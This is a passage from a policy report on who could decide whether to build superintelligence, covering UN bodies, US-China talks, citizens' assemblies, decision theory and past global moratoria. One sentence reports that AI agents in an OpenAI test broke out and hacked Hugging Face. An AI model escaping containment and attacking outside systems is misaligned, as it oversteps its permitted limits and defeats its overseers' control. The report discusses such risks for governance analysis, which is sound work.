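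Governments can also defy the Council. In 2006 it unanimously demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and North Korea has since tested five more. The Council could impose sanctions on a small country that built superintelligence, but not on a permanent member.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence, and its annual reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It could therefore report whether scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, which is one of the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, but it could not recommend building superintelligence.

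The panel warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test broke out and hacked Hugging Face. People who want to build superintelligence may not trust the panel's judgement, because its co-chair, Bengio, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Opponents of building it would have the same doubt about a co-chair who had publicly opposed the Statement.

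The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* describes the forum's task as facilitating discussion, so the forum has no mandate to decide anything. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

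The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity to use it.
- Unequal access to computing power, data and skills affects which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
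- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

None of the four is about how fast AI should advance or whether anyone should build superintelligence. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds no consensus among governments and companies about the risks, what safeguards they require or who should set them. The summary is the co-chairs' own account, so governments can ignore the parts they dislike without breaking a promise. New co-chairs will try to reach "common understandings" at the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

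Governments could give these two bodies more power, but probably not soon. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create them, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the next chance to review them is in 2027 or 2028. Any UN member can propose a resolution on AI before then. But Oweke thinks a larger role for the UN depends on persuading the United States to support it, which he calls "an extremely uphill task". Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, says the power to slow AI development lies with "a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

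### Whether wider membership makes agreement harder

The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes it harder for members to agree on anything substantial. If decisions need consensus, each added member lowers the chance of agreement. For example, if each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 82% for 20 countries but only 14% for all 193 UN members. In practice, governments often follow their allies, so the odds are better than this. A majority vote would avoid the problem, but the outvoted countries might ignore the result.

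At first sight, the 2026 agreements fit the pattern. The Geneva meeting, with 163 delegations, produced general statements. Twenty countries and the European Commission then called for mandatory testing. On 9 November an even smaller group met in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and comply with national authorities' safety standards.

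But governments that disliked the text could stay out of the two smaller groups, so the comparison exaggerates how much having few members helps. The United States and China are only two countries, yet they have agreed on less than the six in Paris. Agreement seems to depend more on whether members want the same thing than on how many there are.

Including a government in a decision does not guarantee that it will accept the outcome. The United States helped to found the UN and has a veto in the Security Council, yet Kratsios told the council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The case for inclusion is stronger for countries without such power. Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa joined the September call, and a rule they had helped to write would be harder to dismiss as a Western project. This does not settle whether countries left out of a decision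 have any duty to obey it.

### Washington and Beijing

Many people think two governments would be enough. The United States and China host nearly all the leading developers and could stop them under their own laws, without waiting for 191 other countries. The two governments discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026.

Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington on 25 September. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that they agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a system for notifying each other of incidents. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". Trump said he would leave regulation as it was and that the Department of Justice was the main safeguard. Governments can turn an idea like incident notification into a treaty quickly, as they did within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, but a country could comply with such a treaty and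 keep building superintelligence.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Neither meeting produced a published commitment to slow down.

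If the two governments agreed on a halt, they could carry out a short delay alone, before developers elsewhere caught up. A conditional halt lasting decades or a permanent ban would require help from other countries, starting with those that supply the hardware. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how two rivals can begin a wider agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty came into force in 1970. Almost every country has since joined, but China and France stayed out until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence survived those exceptions, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a single exception might be enough to defeat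 a ban on it.

A treaty among the leading states, such as the one Scher and colleagues have drafted, would get its mandate from the countries that ratified it and bind only them. In the United States, ratification needs two thirds of the senators present, so a third plus one could block it. A later president might also withdraw, as Trump did in 2019 from a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles. China would have to consider that risk before it closed its own projects. The treaty would therefore need inspections good enough to reveal a breach early, and each side would have to be able to restart its projects if the other did.

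### A joint project led by the United States

Forethought's plan for an international project differs from the other candidates because its members would build superintelligence together. The United States would hold a narrow majority of the votes. The project would have clear authority over its own work and could bind its members, including the United States, which has most of the leading companies. But because the project's purpose is to build superintelligence, its board would decide only when and how to do so. A government that favoured a permanent ban would have no reason to join.

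China is not among the founders. MacAskill has suggested Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that governments set up in 1964, as a model for such a project. The United States held about 61% of Intelsat's votes at first, but agreed to a limit of 40% when members negotiated permanent terms. More than a hundred countries eventually joined. This offers some hope that an unequal project could become fairer. However, the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but two projects racing to build superintelligence would recreate the problem the joint project was supposed to solve.

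Intelsat's members also had years to renegotiate their voting shares. If an American-led project built superintelligence before its members revised their shares, the United States might have little reason to give up its majority.

### A global citizens' assembly

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a body that is independent of both governments and AI companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes two linked races, one between companies and one between countries. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win. That argument would lose its force if the race between countries ended.

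Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a "stag hunt", a story from Rousseau, than to the prisoner's dilemma people often compare them to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag and eat for days, but only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. The hunters all prefer the stag, but they settle for a hare when they stop trusting each other. The stag stands for a pace of development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

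Some invented numbers show what depends on this. They give the value of each outcome to one country:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

The country should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could raise its confidence above that level, so nobody would need to force it to slow down. But if winning the race alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Inspections would then help only if someone could also punish a breach.

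The argument depends on whether each government would rather slow down together than win. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is better than a lead "that might ruin everyone, the leader included". A government that considers extinction unlikely and expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance may disagree. Kratsios's speech suggests that the Trump administration values the lead more than Landemore and Tang do. Trust is also harder to maintain in a larger group. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of keeping to a slowdown, the chance that all of them would do so would be only about 60%.

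Landemore and Tang say the parties to an agreement need verification and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the companies would choose these evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government would have little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity. The assembly would still need technical inspectors, since 1,000 randomly chosen people can't tell what is happening in a data centre. It would judge the inspectors' findings without owing anything to a company or a government.

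Landemore has described separately how the world could deliberate in three tiers, starting with the quickest:

1. AI models ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models produce a draft, broken down by region so that disagreements remain visible.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI programs as facilitators, and correct what the models wrote.
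3. Countries hold their own citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then approves, amends or replaces the earlier drafts.

If time ran out, the world would at least have the first draft. Landemore admits its legitimacy would be limited, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. Her comparison is weaker for superintelligence, because a draft that permitted building it might leave nobody able to correct it, while one that called for waiting would be easier to revise.

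The assembly would have no legal mandate unless governments gave it one. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by several dozen organisations, aims to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, which could be a first step. Including China would be difficult. Landemore hopes to reach most people through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, but these platforms do not officially operate in China, so Chinese companies would have to run their own consultation under the government's supervision. Beijing also tries to keep Taiwan out of international bodies and is unlikely to welcome a plan that Taiwan's cyber ambassador helped to write.

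Landemore does not expect the result to be legally binding, and compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. That might persuade a country that depends on others for hardware. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose government would have to help enforce the penalties for them to work.

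## What happens when no decision is reached

No existing institution could settle whether anyone may build superintelligence, so a global deliberation held today would probably end without a decision. That would prolong any ban already in force, but if there were no ban, it would leave the choice to whoever is able to build superintelligence.

A deadlock can help either side, depending on whether a ban is already in place. Suppose an assembly splits evenly every year for thirty years. Under a ban with no end date, people who want superintelligence lose every year, even though their opponents never win a majority. If there is no ban, the opponents lose as soon as one developer succeeds, because the assembly can no longer decide whether superintelligence gets built.

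### Restraint without a ban

There is currently no ban, and Anthropic is one example of how far a developer will hold back by choice. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

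This was a real decision, but only one company made it, and it covered one model. Anthropic chose the standard, will judge whether it has met that standard, and may change its mind. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. These narrow gaps also limit how long any company can wait alone without falling behind. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused work on its strongest model in September for safety reasons and that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

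Anthropic's delay will probably make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though this may be slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones. Continuing this practice as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

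In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws to slow AI development rather than stop it, calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone at once.

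### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving the choice to developers is risky partly because they compete, but it would be risky even if they all cared only about humanity's welfare, since one of them might misjudge the danger and build superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile, and that member is the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

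Suppose that ten developers could build superintelligence, that building it would be a mistake, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty developers, the chance is about 64%. Real developers read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their mistakes would tend to coincide and these figures are too high. If their mistakes always coincided, the chance would be 5%.

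Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that each member should defer to the group instead of acting on their own judgement. If the ten developers built only when at least six of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall to about three in a million. But they would have to agree to be bound by the vote, and a developer who was sure the others were wrong would be tempted to ignore it.

Giving everyone a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one party's mistake can then block a project that should go ahead. Suppose a ban is in force, superintelligence has become safe, and ten governments must all agree before anyone may build it. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is about a 40% chance that the ban stays. Voting again helps only if every government that refused is willing to reconsider.

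### Why defaults survive

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes how a community's values, procedures and power relations can keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. The paper calls this nondecision-making and distinguishes it from deciding not to decide, which "non-decision" in this report also covers. In one example, taken from a study of an American town, school administrators kept serious complaints to themselves because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values and that the town settled every issue by unanimous vote.

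Diplomats in a consensus-based forum may make the same calculation. The co-chairs' summary of the UN's Geneva meeting on AI listed no agreement on whether anyone should build superintelligence. Powerful governments might have discouraged the subject, or delegates might have cared more about getting access to AI. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, criticises Bachrach and Baratz's concept for failing to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. The summary alone can't show which of these, if either, was present in Geneva.

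Even when a question reaches a vote, the default may survive because too many people can block a change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is required to change the status quo. According to the publisher's summary of Tsebelis's *Veto Players*, policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players or their aims are further apart.

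Suppose three governments must all agree on how long to halt development. They want 5, 10 and 30 years, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own figure. If the default is no halt, all three would accept 8 years. If the default is a 15-year halt, they cannot agree to change it, because the government that wants 30 years blocks anything shorter and the other two block anything longer. Any other default between 5 and 30 years would also stay in place.

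A fourth government that wanted a 12-year halt would not change this, since its aim lies between those of the others. But if it wanted to build now, it would block any halt. The chance of a verdict therefore depends less on the number of veto players than on what the most extreme of them want.

The default also affects what people will agree to. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) study votes in which one body makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The worse the default is for voters, the more that body can extract from them. In Oregon, school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit tied to each district's 1916 budget. Where the limit was very low, voters had to choose between the board's budget and hardly any money for schools. From 1987 to 1990, the state let districts spend at least as much as the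 year before if voters said no. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply reduced the boards' power to win approval for large budgets.

A vote on superintelligence could work the same way. Imagine that the deciding voter wants a ten-year halt and would dislike one that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same number of years. If the default is no halt, she will accept any proposal shorter than 20 years, so campaigners for a long halt can get almost 20 years if they write the proposal. If the default is a 50-year ban, she will accept building immediately, because that is only ten years from her ideal and the ban is 40 years from it. An extreme default therefore gives more power to whoever writes the proposal, which may be the side that dislikes the default.

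### Unknown winners and status quo bias

Voters may reject a change that would benefit most of them if they can't tell in advance who will gain. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed this in 1991. To apply their reasoning to a vote by 100 countries on lifting a ban, suppose 51 countries would gain 5 units of wealth each and 49 would lose 1 unit each. The total gain is 206 units. But only 49 countries know that they will gain. The other 51 know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which, so each expects to lose about 0.76 units on average. Those 51 countries vote no, and their majority keeps the ban in place.

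The same uncertainty can block a halt when there is no ban. A country may not know whether tighter limits on chips would hurt its own industries. In ordinary politics, voters can try a reform and repeal it if too many of them lose, though if they reject it, they never learn who would have gained. They could try a halt in the same way, but they might be unable to undo superintelligence once it was built.

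People may also prefer a default simply because it is familiar. In one experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap one for the other. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had. Their tastes can't explain this, since chance had determined which gift they received. Psychologists and economists call such a preference status quo bias.

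In 2006 Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test for detecting status quo bias. Under this test, someone who objects to both increasing and reducing a quantity should explain why the present amount is about right. Otherwise, there is reason to suspect bias. Someone who opposes both shortening and lengthening a 20-year halt might answer that safety research needs about that long, but citing the figure in the treaty would not be enough.

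For a yes-or-no choice, an assembly could ask its members what they would do if the default were the opposite. A delegate who would support a ban whether or not one already existed gives the same answer both times, as does one who would oppose it either way. A delegate who would leave things alone in both cases might be biased toward the default, but might also have a good reason, because changing a policy takes work, such as setting up inspections or dismantling them.

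### A slow decision or a permanent veto

A default can also end without a verdict. With no ban in place, waiting ends when somebody builds superintelligence. A ban may collapse because a government breaks it or inspectors lose access. In a simple model, a verdict arrives at a constant yearly rate *p* and the default collapses at a constant yearly rate *h*. The chance that the verdict comes first is then *p*/(*p* + *h*), the verdict's share of the combined rate. If *p* is 1% and *h* is 2%, that chance is one third, and the average wait until either happens is about 33 years.

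The two defaults would probably have very different rates of collapse. Suppose that without a ban, *h* is 20%, because several companies are close to building superintelligence. If *p* is 1%, the chance that a verdict comes first is only about 5%. A ban that cut *h* to 2% would raise that chance to one third, even if *p* stayed at 1%. But a ban might also make the decision seem less urgent. If *p* fell to 0.1%, the chance of a verdict would be back at about 5%, despite the extra time. A deadline could keep *p* higher.

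All these rates are invented, and the real ones would change from year to year, but the model helps distinguish a slow decision from a permanent veto. Suppose the ban never collapses, so *h* is zero. If *p* stays at 1%, nobody has a permanent veto, because a verdict will eventually come, after an average of 100 years. Most of those who voted for the ban would not live to see it.

Now suppose *p* starts at 2% and falls by 3% of its value each year, as people grow used to the ban. The yearly rates then never add up to more than 0.02/0.03, or two thirds, so the chance that a verdict ever comes is 1 − e^(−2/3), about 49%. About 40 of those 49 percentage points come from the first fifty years. If there is no verdict by then, the chance of ever getting one is about 14%.

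Early on, these two worlds would be hard to tell apart, since both would have a ban and an unfinished debate. The difference would show in whether the obstacles to a verdict are shrinking. If scientists have settled half the disputed safety questions and some of the governments that opposed lifting the ban have changed their minds, the decision is slow. If governments raise a new objection each time research answers an old one, they are using a veto, even if they still call the ban temporary.

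### The charge that a long reflection would never end

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a long reflection could become permanent. Within decades, many small choices add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government far stronger than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up under it might come to see a static world as proper, even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could then keep it going forever.

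Felix Stocker asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it could work together on philosophy for 10,000 years. He also doubts that it could sustain such a project without authoritarian institutions, because many people would have to give up benefits they could have now.

Larks, who writes on the EA Forum, is more worried that the reflection would fail to find the right answers. In war, trade and engineering, people suffer for misunderstanding the world, and Larks thinks that people cut off from these pressures would reason worse. Without economic growth, one group could become richer only at another's expense, so people would use moral arguments to win resources instead of looking for the truth. In the model, *p* would fall because people got worse at answering the question. Larks would prefer humanity to reflect while its economy grows and it settles space.

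These objections apply less strongly to a ban on superintelligence alone. Under such a ban, people could still trade, invent, improve tool AI and have their theories proved wrong by experiments. Hanson accepts that society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, but a ban with no end date goes beyond that, and decades of inspecting data centres could create institutions with an interest in continuing. His warning about a small group with a veto applies to any ban that only a broad consensus can lift.

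An expiry date would remove that danger, but deadlock would then favour people who want to build superintelligence. No default is neutral, so people have to decide which mistake they would rather make if their successors can't agree.

Another defence is that a reflection would be better than the alternatives even if it never ended. For most of their history, humans lived in societies that changed very slowly, and such a life is still better than extinction. Hanson considers a different alternative, an unregulated future in which human minds run as software and compete with each other, and he would prefer it to an eternal reflection. Some of his critics think such a future would lose most of what people now value, so they disagree with him partly about values and not only about whether a reflection would end.

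### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic argument for waiting. They considered a choice between preserving land and developing it irreversibly. If people expect to learn more about the consequences, preservation has extra value because they can still develop the land later. A calculation that treats the choice as now or never leaves out this extra value, which is called option value.

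Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence would be safe and worth 100, and a 20% chance that it would be a disaster worth −300. Never building it is worth 0. Building now is worth 20 on average, so it looks better than never building. But if research would reveal which case is true, people could wait and build only if it was safe, which is worth 80 on average. The option to wait adds 60, before subtracting any losses from delay, but it would add nothing if research revealed nothing.

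Hanson's objection matters here because the option is worth having only if people can eventually use it. If a ban had a 49% chance of ending in a well-informed verdict, waiting would be worth about 39, which is better than building now. If the chance were below 25%, waiting would be worth less than 20. In the declining model, people who had already waited fifty years would have a 14% chance left, so by these figures they would do better to build without knowing whether it was safe.

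That conclusion depends on how bad the disaster would be. For someone who values it at −1,000, building without further knowledge is worth −120 on average. They would prefer a permanent ban, so the risk of a permanent veto gives them no reason to build now. That risk matters most to people who already think superintelligence is worth building.

Arrow and Fisher's argument also relies on waiting being reversible. The owners of an undeveloped valley lose some income each year, but they still have the valley. Delaying superintelligence also means losing lives, which building it later can't restore. If each year of delay meant a loss of 1 in the example, it would be worth waiting up to 60 years for a reliable answer. With a loss of 10 per year, the limit would be six years.

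In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a personal example of this harm. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei still argues that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

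## How past global moratoria ended, and what forced a decision

In each of the six cases below, governments deadlocked over a dangerous or contested technology, and a default stayed in force while they argued about replacing it. Not all of the cases were moratoria in the strict sense. Only the nuclear case ended in a clear verdict from a body that included most of the world's states.

| Case | Question | Body and rule | Default | Deadline | December 2026 |
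|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | How long should the Non-Proliferation Treaty last? | Conference of the parties; majority of all parties | Unclear; the treaty might have lapsed | 1995, under the treaty | Treaty has no end date |
| Smallpox virus | Should two laboratories destroy the last stocks? | World Health Assembly; consensus in practice | They keep the virus | June 1999, later dropped | They still have it |
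| Modified crops | Should the EU resume approvals? | EU ministers by weighted majority; the Commission if they deadlock | No new approvals | None for the halt itself | EU approves imports but allows almost no growing |
| Human cloning | Which kinds should a treaty ban? | UN General Assembly; majority | National laws | None | No treaty |
| Autonomous weapons | Should states negotiate binding rules? | Parties to a UN weapons convention; consensus | No specific treaty | 2026, at the UN Secretary-General's urging | Talks run until 2028 |
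| Deep-sea mining | On what terms may companies mine? | Council of the International Seabed Authority; consensus on rules | No commercial mining | July 2023 | No rules; the US issues its own licences |

### The treaty that set its own deadline

When governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, West Germany and Italy were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons permanently. Article X therefore required a conference 25 years after the treaty came into force, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

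The conference to decide how long to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April 1995. The treaty had 178 parties, so 90 votes were enough to decide, and more than 100 parties sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. Some states without nuclear weapons wanted renewable terms instead, because each renewal would have let them press the nuclear powers to disarm. But they could not block a majority, and lawyers disagreed about whether the treaty would survive if the conference ended without a decision. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, alongside promises on disarmament and the Middle East that helped to persuade reluctant states.

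This was a verdict in nearly every respect. The parties chose an option on a known date, under a rule they had accepted in advance, and the decision bound even those that had preferred another option. It did not bind India, Israel or Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty.

### Deadlines that cost nobody anything

After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, governments agreed to keep the virus only in one American and one Russian laboratory. WHO's *Smallpox* recounts that member states decided in 1996 that the stocks should be destroyed in June 1999. Before that date, they allowed "temporary retention" for research. WHO inspectors were still checking the American laboratory in the spring of 2026.

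The two countries that hold the smallpox virus had no reason to fear another delay. In 2011 they proposed waiting five years before discussing a date for destroying it, while many other countries wanted it destroyed as soon as possible. After two days of argument, the World Health Assembly's members postponed the discussion for three years, according to Medical Xpress (2011). CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* reports four other postponements since 1996.

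WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that the members had also made their agreement conditional, and would set a date for destroying the virus when "research outcomes crucial to an improved public health response" allowed. In 2018 most of WHO's expert committee saw no need to keep live virus for developing safer vaccines, apart from studies that already had approval. The committee was split over whether diagnostic tests required live virus, but most members thought drug research still did. The United States had just approved the first smallpox drug, and the committee wanted a second that worked differently. American regulators approved one in 2021. In November 2024 the committee recommended developing more drugs, according to WHO, after early data showed rare cases of resistance to the first.

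There were reasonable grounds for this. Mpox, a related disease, had caused two international emergencies, and member states said the smallpox research had helped. But new needs have kept appearing as researchers met old ones, and the two governments that would have to act have been content to wait.

The delay has also made the original decision less useful. By 2016 scientists had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, so destroying the smallpox stocks would no longer guarantee that nobody had the virus. A halt on superintelligence could weaken in the same way. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, developers would need less than half a per cent of the original amount, and inspectors would have to monitor far smaller computers. Their draft treaty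 therefore restricts research as well as chips.

UN Secretary-General Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but he had no power over states that ignored him. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the November 2026 meeting in Geneva of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient. Because the parties decide by consensus, this opposition was enough to prevent treaty negotiations from starting.

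A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77% of its members, enough to have won a vote under a two-thirds rule. Instead, experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. However, the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

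The deep-sea mining deadline did have a penalty. Under a 1994 agreement, a government whose company wants to mine the international seabed can ask the Seabed Authority to finish its mining rules within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, its council must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru made this request for Nori, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company.

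July 2023 passed without any rules. Council members disagreed about whether the clause obliged them to approve an application or only to consider one, and Nori had not submitted one by then. In 2025 its parent company turned to the United States, which has never ratified the law of the sea convention. Mathlouthi (2026) reports in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States has begun to license mining in the Pacific under its own law.

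More than 40 governments oppose deep-sea mining or support a moratorium on it, according to a press release from a campaign group, the Center for Biological Diversity (*Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026). The International Seabed Authority ended its 2026 session without agreeing on rules, dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported. The mining company Nori and a sister company have taken the Authority to an international tribunal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contentious case before the tribunal's seabed chamber.

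### An outside complaint and a weaker text

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998, though no law required it to. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the crops. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have pushed applications forward and decided them itself if ministers deadlocked, but for years it didn't.

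The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops. The EU's new labelling rules took effect in April 2004. Ministers then deadlocked over a variety of modified sweetcorn, and the Commission approved it in May, ending the halt. The trade panel reported more than two years later, in 2006. It found that the EU had broken trade law through "undue delay", but said it was not judging whether modified crops were safe.

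A ruling in the lawsuit therefore can't have ended the halt, though the threat of one may have encouraged the Commission to act. A treaty on superintelligence could also have a second body that decides when the first is deadlocked and a court that can find a delay unlawful. Under a ban, these would mainly help people applying for permission to build.

Governments agreed much more widely on a principle in the cloning case, where almost all of them opposed cloning babies. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against it. The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the issue. Governments eventually gave up on a treaty and in 2005 passed a non-binding declaration, whose wording about human dignity each side could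 interpret differently.

The narrow cloning ban failed because some of its supporters would not accept it without a wider ban that included research cloning. Campaigners against superintelligence could make the same mistake if they refused a treaty that did not also restrict chatbots or military AI. But a government that thinks research cloning is killing might reasonably refuse to sign a treaty that seems to tolerate it.

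### What separated the verdict from drift

Four of the six cases had a deadline, but only the nuclear conference's deadline produced a verdict. The conference could not postpone its decision without putting the treaty at risk, and most of the parties wanted to keep the treaty. Governments could move the smallpox deadline whenever they liked. There was no penalty for missing Guterres's deadline, and governments disagreed about the penalty for missing the seabed deadline.

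The voting rule mattered too. A majority could settle the nuclear question, whereas one determined government could prevent consensus on autonomous weapons. But majority rule was not enough for a verdict on cloning, because the General Assembly's majority could not bind the minority. The nuclear conference also had a short list of options, while delegates to the cloning talks had to agree on what the question was.

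Another possible explanation is that the great powers' agreement produced the nuclear verdict and the deadline only fixed its date. In 1995 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all wanted the same result. By contrast, the United States and Russia opposed both destroying the smallpox virus and starting negotiations on a weapons treaty, and the United States acted on its own on seabed mining.

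Six cases cannot settle what forces a decision. They are not a random sample, and the one clear success had at least four possible causes (the deadline, the voting rule, the list of options and the great powers' agreement). The nuclear parties were also renewing a rule, which is easier than creating one. Choosing other cases would have given a different picture. For example, leading biologists called for a pause in some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, and seven months later scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety guidelines. They were a small profession that could largely police itself.

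Still, the 1995 conference is enough to show that a near-global body can decide a question of this importance, and the smallpox case is enough to show that setting a date does not always force a decision. Estimating how often a deadline would work for superintelligence would require many more cases, chosen without regard to how they ended.

### MacAskill's convention

MacAskill has sketched a way to force a decision about AI at a particular moment. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His plan has four steps:

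1. **A threshold.** Governments agree in advance on what would mark the start of the explosion. Technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic data serve as guidelines.
2. **An expert panel.** Leading experts decide whether AI has crossed the threshold.
3. **A one-month pause.** The United States, having committed itself beforehand, stops developing frontier AI for a month and calls a convention. Other countries can send delegates if they verifiably pause too and do not steal AI models.
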